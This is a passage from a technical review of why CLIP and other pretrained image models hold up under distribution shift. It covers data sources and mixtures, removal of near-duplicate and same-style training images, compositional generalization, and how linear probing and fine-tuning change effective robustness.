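As before, each input is the class label (+1 or −1) times a vector, plus random noise, but the direction of the vector now differs between datasets. The training set has direction θ, and the two test sets have directions θ_ID and θ_OOD. Each test set also has a signal-to-noise ratio r, which is high when the classes are easy to separate. A linear classifier trained on this data learns θ plus some random error. In high dimensions, its accuracy on a test set satisfies

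Φ⁻¹(acc) = r_test · cos(θ_test, θ) · k

The factor k depends on the number of training examples, their noise and the training algorithm. It doesn't depend on the test set, so it cancels when we compare the two accuracies:

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = [r_OOD · cos(θ_OOD, θ)] / [r_ID · cos(θ_ID, θ)] · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)

The fraction is the slope of the line. More examples from the same source increase k, which raises both accuracies and moves the model along its line. A different source changes the two cosines and gives a different line. A model has high effective robustness only if the direction of its training data is well aligned with the shifted test set relative to the familiar one.

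Training on a mixture gives the classifier an average of the two sources' directions, weighted by the number of examples from each. The numerator and denominator of the mixture's slope are then weighted sums of the two sources' numerators and denominators, with the same weights in both. If the denominators are positive, a fraction combined this way always lies between the original two. For example, 4/8 and 9/10 combine to (4 + 9)/(8 + 10) = 13/18.

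Here is an invented case with equal signal-to-noise ratios and directions of equal length:

| Training data | Alignment with ID test | Alignment with OOD test | Slope | OOD accuracy at 80% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Source B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 78% |
| Equal mixture | – | – | 0.65 | 71% |

Source A has the worse slope, but it is better aligned with the ID test, so it would need fewer examples to reach 80% accuracy on that test. This is one way a source can need few examples to reach high ID accuracy and still give poor robustness.

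A linear classifier can only average its sources, but a deep network could in principle learn separate features from each and use whichever suit the image. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out better results from mixtures of real images. The evidence that CLIP doesn't do this, at least when trained on 15 to 30 million pairs, comes from the experiments with YFCC and LAION.

Nguyen and colleagues also use the linear model to explain the effect of filtering. LAION's creators took image-text pairs from Common Crawl and discarded those whose image and text had a similarity below 0.3 according to one of OpenAI's CLIP models. It wasn't obvious that data selected by an existing model would be good for training new ones. In the linear model, filtering moves the average direction of the remaining data towards that of the filtering model. If the filtering model has a better slope than the unfiltered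 data would give, training on the filtered data improves the slope, but not beyond the filtering model's own. Nobody had measured whether this condition holds for Common Crawl and CLIP, so this is only a possible explanation of LAION's success.

The experiments on single sources used at most 15 million image-text pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues defend extrapolating to larger scales on the grounds that small CLIP models and OpenAI's large ones have followed the same trend. The sources are also mixtures. LAION contains photographs, paintings and diagrams, so we can't tell from a difference between LAION and YFCC which of these image types matters.

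### Quantity, labels and diversity

A more direct approach is to change one property of a dataset at a time. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this with ordinary classifiers. They pretrained networks on altered versions of ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, then fine-tuned them on iWildCam, the wildlife task from Miller and colleagues' survey. They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which gives rare and common species equal weight, and compared trend lines as the other studies did.

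iWildCam is a natural choice because pretraining on ImageNet had given a clearly higher line there than training from scratch. The question is how much of that gain survives each change to the pretraining data:

| Change to the pretraining data | Effect on the trend line after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer images | Lower, but 25,000 images still give a large gain |
| Only 5,000 images | About the same as no pretraining |
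| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| Merged into 85 or 37 | No further loss |
| Merged into 17 | Lower again |
| Merged into 5 | Still clearly above no pretraining |
| Only animals, or only inanimate objects | No difference between the two |
| More classes with fewer images each, same total | No difference |
| More varied images within each class, same total | No difference |
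| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | Much lower, but above no pretraining |

Most surprisingly, networks pretrained on about 600,000 images of objects were as robust on iWildCam, where every class is an animal, as networks pretrained on about as many images of animals. Few of the object images seem to show animals as well, since an expert-checked sample suggests that labels of both kinds apply to only 1.1% of images. So pretraining's contribution here isn't mainly knowledge of the categories in the task.

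Robustness depends on the kind of pretraining images as well as their number. Pretraining on natural-looking images gave much more robustness than pretraining on ten times as many fractals. Images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, helped close the gap between fractals and photographs, so the images don't have to be real photographs.

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the amount of pretraining data is the main factor. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the title of *Quality Not Quantity* and with the earlier subsampling experiments, in which smaller training sets moved models along the line. Those experiments changed the size of the only training set, whereas a fine-tuned network learns from two datasets. A network with no pretraining is on the lower line by definition, and adding pretraining images may increase the pretraining set's influence on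 the final network, much as changing the proportions of a mixture does. If so, the source of the pretraining data determines which line a model can reach and its quantity how close the model gets.

The study tests only a narrow range of diversity, though. ImageNet and iNaturalist both consist mainly of photographs, and iWildCam's shift is a change of camera, not of style. The finding that extra subclasses or categories don't help is therefore weak evidence about whether adding sketches to photographs would. The baseline is also rough, because iWildCam models trained from scratch follow their trend line only loosely. We should therefore trust the large differences in the table more than the small ones.

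### Very unequal class frequencies

Ramanujan and colleagues balanced the classes in their subsampling experiments, but in web data a few ImageNet classes appear in a huge number of captions and many appear in very few. An ordinary classifier trained on such unbalanced data tends to favour the frequent classes. Wen, Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP does so much less (*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, 2024).

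In their study, "robustness" means that a class's frequency in the training data has little influence on the model. They measure this by how weakly the number of training images in a class correlates with the model's accuracy on that class and with how often the model predicts it. This is a property of a model on one test set, so it isn't effective robustness, and a model could have one without the other.

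One cause Wen and colleagues identify is the form of the training task. A classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes at every step, so the common classes are always among the wrong answers it must reject. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch. On ImageNet-Captions, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains about 600 different classes, and on a broad web dataset a batch would contain a much smaller fraction of all the concepts. So when an image shows a rare object, many of the common ones are absent from the comparison. Wen and colleagues gave an ordinary classifier a similar task by having it choose from a random subset of classes at each step. With about 100 classes per step, it became less biased and more accurate.

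More descriptive captions, larger datasets and more variety within each class also reduced CLIP's bias. Greater imbalance increased it, so web data doesn't help in every respect. CLIP also benefited from pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An ordinary classifier can't use those pictures unless someone labels them.

CLIP's tolerance for rare classes has limits. When Wen and colleagues cut the rarest classes to one example each, or to none, CLIP trained from scratch on this small dataset failed on those classes. It did much better with a frozen text encoder from an already trained CLIP model, which had learned about those classes from other data. An ordinary classifier could match this result only by using both class vectors from that text encoder and random subsets of classes during training.

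These results help explain how CLIP can learn from uncurated data at all. They may also partly explain why classifiers trained on labels from web captions often did badly in the controlled experiments. Fang and colleagues' YFCC labels, for example, were extremely uneven across classes. But a better balance between common and rare classes doesn't by itself explain why CLIP recognises a sketch of a common class, such as a dog, when an ImageNet classifier doesn't.

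### Near-copies of the test images

The simplest explanation is that CLIP was already trained on the sketches. ImageNet-Sketch counts as out-of-distribution because it looks unlike ImageNet, but it may still look like images on the web. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, the public dataset that other researchers had used to reproduce CLIP.

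Image similarity here is the cosine similarity of two images' vectors in a pretrained CLIP model, which captures both content and style. By this measure, 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 18 have one in ImageNet's training set. Of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 1,336 have a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set and 70 have one in LAION-400M. ObjectNet has no near-duplicates in either training set.

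If 3.1% of a test set has near-duplicates in the training data, those duplicates can't directly add more than 3.1 points of accuracy, so they can't explain a gap of 30 or more. Images that are very similar but not near-duplicates could have a larger effect. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the most similar LAION image was quite different (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% when LAION contained a copy. That correlation alone doesn't show that similar images raise accuracy, because an odd drawing with no close match on the web may be hard for any model. The group therefore removed similar images from the training data and retrained CLIP.

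They first removed duplicates within LAION-400M, leaving about 200 million images, a set they call LAION-200M. Then they applied this rule:

1. Add ImageNet's training images to the dataset, with captions of the form "a photo of a {object class}".
2. Take one test sketch and find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set. The similarity of the two is the limit for this sketch.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than this limit.
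4. Repeat this for every image in ImageNet-Sketch. A LAION image goes if it exceeds the limit for even one of them.
5. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.60. Pruning removes a LAION drawing with a similarity of 0.70 to that sketch but keeps one with 0.55, unless it is too close to another test sketch. After pruning, each test sketch is exactly as far from its nearest training image as from its nearest ImageNet image. If close matches explained CLIP's advantage, most of that advantage should disappear.

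| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the 8.3 million training images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points. An ImageNet-trained model with the retrained CLIP model's ID accuracy of 68.3% should score about 14% on sketches. The retrained model was still about 31 points above this trend line, compared with about 36 points before pruning, so the removed images account for roughly 15% of the effective robustness on this test set. Pruning against ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet removed fewer than 300,000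 images and hardly changed any result.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model, and the choice of model could affect which images they removed. They compared their nearest-neighbour similarities with those from a larger CLIP model, and the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the test set. They can't guarantee that they found every similar image, but a different CLIP model would have given broadly similar limits.

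A more important weakness is that the rule limits how close the closest training image can be, but not how many images can be almost as close. For ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million images in the pruned LAION data come within 10% of the limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. A model can learn a lot about drawings from millions of moderately similar ones.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the relevance of the training images matters far more than their total number. The researchers kept only the 100 million LAION images closest to the six test sets. CLIP trained on this quarter of LAION-400M averaged 50.7% over those test sets, nearly the same as the 51.1% it averaged when trained on the full dataset. A model trained on 100 million images chosen by a general method for removing redundant data averaged 43.7%. Because the selection used the test images, it isn't a fair way to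 build a dataset for these benchmarks, but it does show that most of the other 300 million images contributed little to these scores.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features. They also noted that their rule for removing images might remove a sketch of a dog but leave sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP might instead be combining what it learned from those sketches with what it learned from ordinary photographs of dogs.

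### Removing a whole style

A year later, part of the same group removed the test style from the training data altogether. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes copies of individual test images from domain contamination, where a domain is a group of images with a common style. Training data is contaminated in this sense if it includes any images in the test style, such as drawings, even if they all show things that aren't in the test set.

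To find the contaminating images, one annotator sorted 19,000 LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Photographs and realistic renders with fine texture counted as natural, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A photograph with a large drawn element was ambiguous. The researchers then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and applied them to all of LAION-200M. They set a strict threshold, at which 98% of the images accepted into each group were correct on validation data, and excluded images that didn't meet it.

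LAION-Natural contains about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition contains about 16 million. Renditions therefore make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The dataset that the 2023 study pruned against all six test sets still contained at least 11 million renditions.

The group trained the same type of CLIP model on several datasets of about 57 million images each. The natural column below averages five test sets, including ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The rendition column averages ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from the DomainNet benchmark, one each for paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. Because many of these test sets contained some images of the wrong kind, the group also reports results on cleaned versions.

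| Training data | Natural | Renditions | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| The same with 16 million replaced | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half on the standard test sets and by more than half on the cleaned ones, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. In the replacement experiment, putting back only clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy. This suggests that the drop came from the missing renditions rather than from the many ambiguous LAION images that LAION-Natural also lacks.

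The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs alone didn't close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales but couldn't test it. They also didn't control which objects appear in the two datasets. If renditions on the web cover some test classes better than photographs do, part of the effect could come from the objects rather than the style.

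The 2024 study disputes the 2023 study's conclusion, but their measurements are compatible. Removing the closest matches to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 5.4 points because millions of other renditions remained in the training data. Removing all clear renditions lowered it far more. CLIP needs some exposure to drawings or similar styles to do as well as it does on sketches, but it doesn't need near-copies of the test images. The 2023 study inferred that CLIP's remaining accuracy on sketches came from general features that would extend to an unfamiliar style, and that inference no longer holds.

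Subtracting one study's loss from the other's wouldn't give the exact contribution of moderately similar renditions, because the earlier models trained on about 190 million images and the later ones on 57 million, and the later averages cover more test sets.

Training on natural images did improve accuracy on renditions to some extent. In a further experiment, the group added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them, but adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images. This is useful for building datasets, although the study is inconsistent about the best ratio. The text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, while a figure caption gives the opposite ratio.

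Effective robustness changed in the same way as accuracy. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION-Natural models were much closer to the ImageNet line than the other CLIP models. Models trained on mixtures were in between, which agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' results. The pattern is easier to interpret here because the styles of the two mixed datasets are known.

On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, however, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Renditions therefore can't explain CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs of household objects, and neither can near-copies, because LAION contains no near-copies of ObjectNet images. Some property of the web's photographs must be responsible, perhaps their range of viewpoints and backgrounds, but these experiments don't identify which one.

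The result on renditions has made some researchers doubt the standard tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that these tests may overestimate CLIP's robustness to data that is new to it, and proposes harder ones. It is difficult to find images unlike those a web-trained model was trained on. Although ImageNet-Sketch is still a fair test of whether CLIP can recognise sketches, it is a poor test of whether CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data.

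### Combining known objects with known styles

If CLIP has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, can it recognise a sketch of a dog? This ability is called compositional generalization, and it would explain why sketches of other things are so useful. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tests it directly. The researchers combined a base set of mostly photographs with chosen styles from DomainNet and kept the total size similar. They then measured accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of held-out classes:

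| Training images | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes in the test vocabulary | 19.2% |
| Photographs, and sketches of classes outside the test vocabulary | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other classes in the vocabulary | 28.1% |
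| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of classes outside the vocabulary | 36.9% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

The test vocabulary is the list of classes CLIP has to choose from. Sketches of other classes on that list didn't help, and with four other styles present they made the result slightly worse. The researchers suspected that if every training sketch shows one of a few classes, CLIP may learn the shortcut that a sketch must belong to one of them. They therefore replaced these sketches with sketches of classes outside the test vocabulary, and accuracy rose by about 8 points without the other styles and 9 with them.

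These numbers support the compositional explanation of the 2023 pruning experiment. Sketches of unrelated things can help CLIP recognise sketches of objects it knows only from photographs or other styles. Paintings, clip art and similar images help even when training includes no sketches. Both kinds of image were still plentiful after Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the closest matches. Direct examples remain valuable, though, since the best mixture without sketches of the held-out classes was 7 points worse than the one that included them.

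Transfer between styles also has limits, as even the most varied training mixtures failed on very simple doodles. The researchers attribute this to a lack of shared internal features. When CLIP generalized well, its intermediate layers represented the same object similarly across styles, and it used more of the same internal components to process them. It shared much less between doodles and other styles. The number of training styles is therefore a poor guide to robustness, because the benefit depends on how the added styles relate to the test style.

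*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) studies the role of combinations in a simpler setting. The images vary in two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. Networks train on only k combinations for each value and are tested on the rest. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, a network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations. The researchers can then compare the effect of adding more images of familiar combinations with that of adding new combinations.

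More images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on unseen ones. More values and more combinations did. With little diversity, the networks relied on misleading cues. With high diversity, they came to represent an image as a sum of one vector for each property:

u(colour, shape) = u(colour) + u(shape)

This structure makes new combinations easy. For a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, the representation of a blue square follows from the other three:

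u(blue, square) = u(blue, circle) − u(red, circle) + u(red, square)

In the same way, a model with this structure could get from a photograph of a dog to a sketch of one by adding the difference between a cat sketch and a cat photograph. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with such a representation, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalization. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues the converse, that generalization requires additive representations with separate properties in perpendicular directions, given its assumptions about what a model should be able to do.

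Existing models have this structure only partly. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and the image-only DINO by training small classifiers on their frozen features. Both did better than chance on unseen combinations, but neither was perfect, even though the researchers gave them an advantage by using the test set to choose the best version of each classifier. Web data may be part of the problem. When the researchers counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M's captions, they found that most possible pairs never occurred, even when both words were common.

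Pictures with several objects are harder, because a model must also track which property belongs to which object. A red cube beside a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a blue cube beside a red sphere. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP's way of linking properties to objects doesn't extend to unseen combinations. The researchers also trained similar two-encoder models from scratch on synthetic scenes and varied how many of the possible objects appeared in training. Models trained on a small share of the objects recognised individual properties but did little better on whole objects than a model that ignores which properties go together, while those trained on a large share recognised unseen objects almost perfectly. The failure therefore isn't inherent in this type of model, but the researchers removed it in small artificial scenes where they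 could control every combination.

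## What fine-tuning does to effective robustness

Most people who use a pretrained model first fine-tune it on labelled examples of their own task, which makes it more accurate on that task. However, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet removes most of its effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Radford and colleagues noticed this in the original CLIP study. They left the image encoder unchanged and trained a new linear classifier on its features with ImageNet's labelled images, a procedure called linear probing. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, repeated the test and also tried full fine-tuning, which updates the encoder as well as the classifier:

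| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| Linear probing | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |

Both procedures improved accuracy on ImageNetV2 and reduced it on the other four shifted sets. Because the fine-tuned models were trained from the zero-shot model, we can also calculate their relative robustness, τ. For full fine-tuning, τ is +6.3 on ImageNetV2 but −9.2 on ImageNet-R and −12.3 on ImageNet-A.

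Accuracy on ImageNetV2 also rises less than it would for an ordinary model with the same gain on ImageNet. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) fitted a baseline for ImageNetV2 on the logit scale, with slope w = 0.9225 and intercept b = −0.4896. The baseline predicts 64.7% for the zero-shot model and 75.5% for the linear probe, a rise of 10.8 points. Actual accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, so ρ fell from 5.8 to 0.3. After full fine-tuning, ρ is −0.1.

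### Effective robustness in the middle of training

These figures compare only the start and end of fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues measured ρ after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Most of their models were Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which are ResNets of several sizes, pretrained on ImageNet, the full ImageNet collection or Google's JFT images. They fine-tuned these on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned six common ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10. As a control, they trained networks of the same designs from random weights.

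The pretrained models started near the trend line, rose above it, peaked and gradually fell back. At the peak, the best of them had about as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as zero-shot CLIP. The randomly initialized networks had no significant effective robustness at any stage. The curves had much the same shape with different learning rates and with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

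Accuracy on the shifted test set kept rising while ρ fell, but by less than the trend line predicts from the models' gains on the original test set. The decline also depended on the shift, and Andreassen and colleagues don't know why. When a large JFT-pretrained model finished training on ImageNet, its ρ was near zero on ImageNetV2 but still positive on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

Part of the peak comes from the definition of ρ. A model that loses no accuracy under the shift has the largest ρ one would normally expect, and this maximum depends on the model's ID accuracy. On the ImageNetV2 line, it is 8.1 points at 30% ID accuracy, 12.9 at 60% and 7.7 at 90%. A model that always reached 40% of the maximum would have a ρ of 3.2, then 5.2, then 3.1, even though its robustness relative to the maximum stayed the same. When Andreassen and colleagues divided ρ by this maximum, most of the early rise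 disappeared. The later decline remained, so the scale does not explain the loss of effective robustness.

Mixing a good classifier with a bad one can also raise ρ. Suppose an ordinary model with 85% ID accuracy guesses at random on half of the images. Its ID accuracy falls to about 43% and its ImageNetV2 accuracy to 38%. The line predicts 32% at that ID accuracy, so ρ is 6. A half-trained classifier on good features might behave partly like this mixture if it has learned some classes well and others hardly at all. A given ρ is therefore weaker evidence in the middle of training than in a finished model with high accuracy.

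One fully trained model avoids this problem. Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's categories to ImageNet's by hand so that a BiT model could classify ImageNet pictures without fine-tuning. Its ρ on ImageNetV2 was about the same as that of the best zero-shot CLIP model, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. The BiT model is an ordinary classifier with no text encoder or contrastive loss, so neither is necessary for that much effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues take this as a sign that much of CLIP's ρ comes from using the model zero-shot.

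### Pretraining data and the height of the peak

To test the effect of dataset size, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned BiT models pretrained on random fractions of JFT. Peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, a replica of CIFAR-10, rose with the number of pretraining images and then levelled off. A model pretrained on 32 million images had the highest peak. The researchers suspect that the peak levelled off because the number of pretraining steps was fixed and may have been too small for the models to benefit from a larger dataset.

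Ramanujan and colleagues also found in their wildlife experiments that more pretraining images helped. The extra images again came from outside the test distribution, unlike those in Taori and colleagues' subsampling experiments.

Diversity had a similar effect, although it is harder to isolate because more diverse datasets were also larger. For the two larger BiT sizes, pretraining on JFT gave the highest peak and pretraining on standard ImageNet the lowest. In a comparison of two models pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, training one further on the standard 1,000 classes before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered its peak by about one point. Larger networks usually had higher peaks too. The smallest BiT model was an exception to both patterns, since the version pretrained on standard ImageNet had the highest peak at that size.

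The difficulty of the fine-tuning examples also mattered. Andreassen and colleagues trained models on the 5,000 easiest, 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10's training set, with 500 per class. Training on the hard images gave the highest effective robustness, with or without pretraining, but lower ID accuracy than training on random images. One explanation is that CIFAR-10.1 contains more difficult images than CIFAR-10, which would make the hard training images more like those in CIFAR-10.1. The researchers also tried to get both high effective robustness and high accuracy by phasing out easy images during training, but did not succeed.

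### Robust models make different mistakes

Mania and Sra offered two explanations for a model above the trend line. Either it makes different mistakes from other models, or the shift between the image distributions is larger. Andreassen and colleagues checked both explanations on a BiT model at its peak effective robustness and on zero-shot CLIP.

The two models made different mistakes from the ordinary models. Both had a higher dominance probability on ImageNet, meaning that in a pair with unequal accuracy, the weaker model was more often right where the stronger one was wrong. The two image distributions still looked about as similar as before. Across sets of three models, 99.8% of the patterns of right and wrong answers stayed within the limits that Mania and Sra had proposed.

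Andreassen and colleagues then looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, about 2,400 pictures, that every ordinary model in their collection got wrong. The BiT model got 237 of them right, about 10%, and a small zero-shot CLIP model got about 8%. Random guessing would get two or three right. The 237 images come from 198 classes, with at most three per class, and the researchers saw no pattern when they inspected them. Their explanation is that varied pretraining data changes which images are difficult for a model.

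After fine-tuning, the BiT model's mistakes looked more like those of ordinary models. CLIP's were still unusual after linear probing, even though its ρ was close to zero. So a model can be on the trend line and still differ considerably from models trained only on ImageNet. Unusual mistakes can raise ρ, but they don't guarantee a positive ρ.

In a small experiment by Andreassen and colleagues, forgetting the pretraining task and losing effective robustness on the new one were separate effects. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they kept showing it ImageNet pictures during fine-tuning, its ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but its ρ on CIFAR-10.1 was no higher. Keeping the original classifier's weights close to their starting values didn't raise ρ either.

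### How fine-tuning can distort features

Full fine-tuning also lowered CLIP's plain accuracy on renditions, odd viewpoints and difficult photographs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for such losses. Fine-tuning usually starts with good features and a randomly initialized final layer, the head. As the head learns, the features also change, but mainly for inputs like the training examples. The head then fits the changed features and works badly on inputs whose features did not change.

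They prove this for a two-layer linear model, whose prediction is

f(x) = vᵀBx

where B turns an input x into features and v is the head. For one training example with target y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ

The last factor confines the change in B to the direction of x. If u is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input, Bu doesn't change, so inputs in the direction of u keep their pretrained features.

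Here is an invented example. Let the correct function be y = 1.6x₁ + 1.2x₂, and let pretraining supply the perfect feature 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, which only needs multiplying by 2. All the training inputs are along x₁, and the head starts at zero. With v as the head and b₁ and b₂ as the two feature weights, full fine-tuning keeps v² − b₁² constant. Together with the requirement that v·b₁ = 1.6 on the training data, this determines where training ends:

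| Method | b₁ | b₂ | Head v | Prediction for (1, 0), correct answer 1.6 | Prediction for (0, 1), correct answer 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probing | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.60 | 0.69 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but full fine-tuning makes wrong predictions in the unfamiliar direction. It fits the data partly by increasing b₁, so the head stops at 1.15 instead of 2, and the feature weight b₂ does not increase to compensate.

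The error arises because the head and the features change together. Large early updates aren't the cause, since the calculation, like the proof, assumes infinitely small steps. Early stopping wouldn't help, because the head never passes through 2 during training.

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error that applies at every moment of fine-tuning:

√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

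L_OOD is the mean squared error on the shifted data, and σ measures how much those data vary in the direction where they vary least. k is the number of features, w is the correct linear function, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. θ is the largest angle between the directions the features use and the directions missing from the training data. φ measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the correct head v\*, with φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|.

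In the example above, φ is 4, ‖w‖ is 2 and cos θ is 0.6. If the shifted inputs vary equally in both directions with σ = 1, the bound gives a typical error of at least 0.27, and the actual typical error is 0.51.

The dependence on φ suggests training the head alone until it fits, then fine-tuning the whole network, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. In the example, the head reaches 2 in the first stage. The training error is then zero, so the second stage changes nothing and the model stays correct everywhere. They prove the same result for perfect features in general. They have no such guarantee for imperfect features, where the case for LP-FT is experimental.

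### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on ten shifts, with a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and pretrained ResNet-50s for the other datasets. Here are some of the results:

| Training data and test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Head first, then full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL (another image collection) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
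| DomainNet sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average over all ten shifted tests | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average over the familiar tests | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted tests, all except the close replicas CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. These exceptions agree with the theory, which applies when test inputs are unlike the training data. LP-FT had the best average on both in-distribution and shifted tests. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3% under shift, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

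They also measured how far the features moved on a task with 17 kinds of animal, where the shifted test showed different species from the training set. Full fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones, while LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. The much smaller movement under LP-FT is good support for the remedy. Full fine-tuning moved the features more for familiar images than for shifted ones, as predicted, but only by about 13%, whereas in the linear model some features don't move at all. A milder effect is to be expected because real shifted images share many directions with the training images.

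Feature distortion can't be the main reason that ρ vanishes on ImageNetV2. Linear probing doesn't change the features, yet it removed nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness there. Andreassen and colleagues also trained only the head in their runs with pretrained BiT models. For the six common networks, they found that ρ rose and fell by about the same amount with head-only training as with full fine-tuning.

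The ImageNet results of Kumar and colleagues show the same thing. Full fine-tuning gave 81.7% on ImageNet and 71.5% on ImageNetV2, while linear probing gave 79.7% and 69.7%. On the baseline used above, their ρ values are 0.6 and 1.3, so both models are close to the line. But linear probing was 18 points better on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Distortion is a plausible explanation for these differences between the two methods, but it doesn't explain what both lose compared with zero-shot CLIP.

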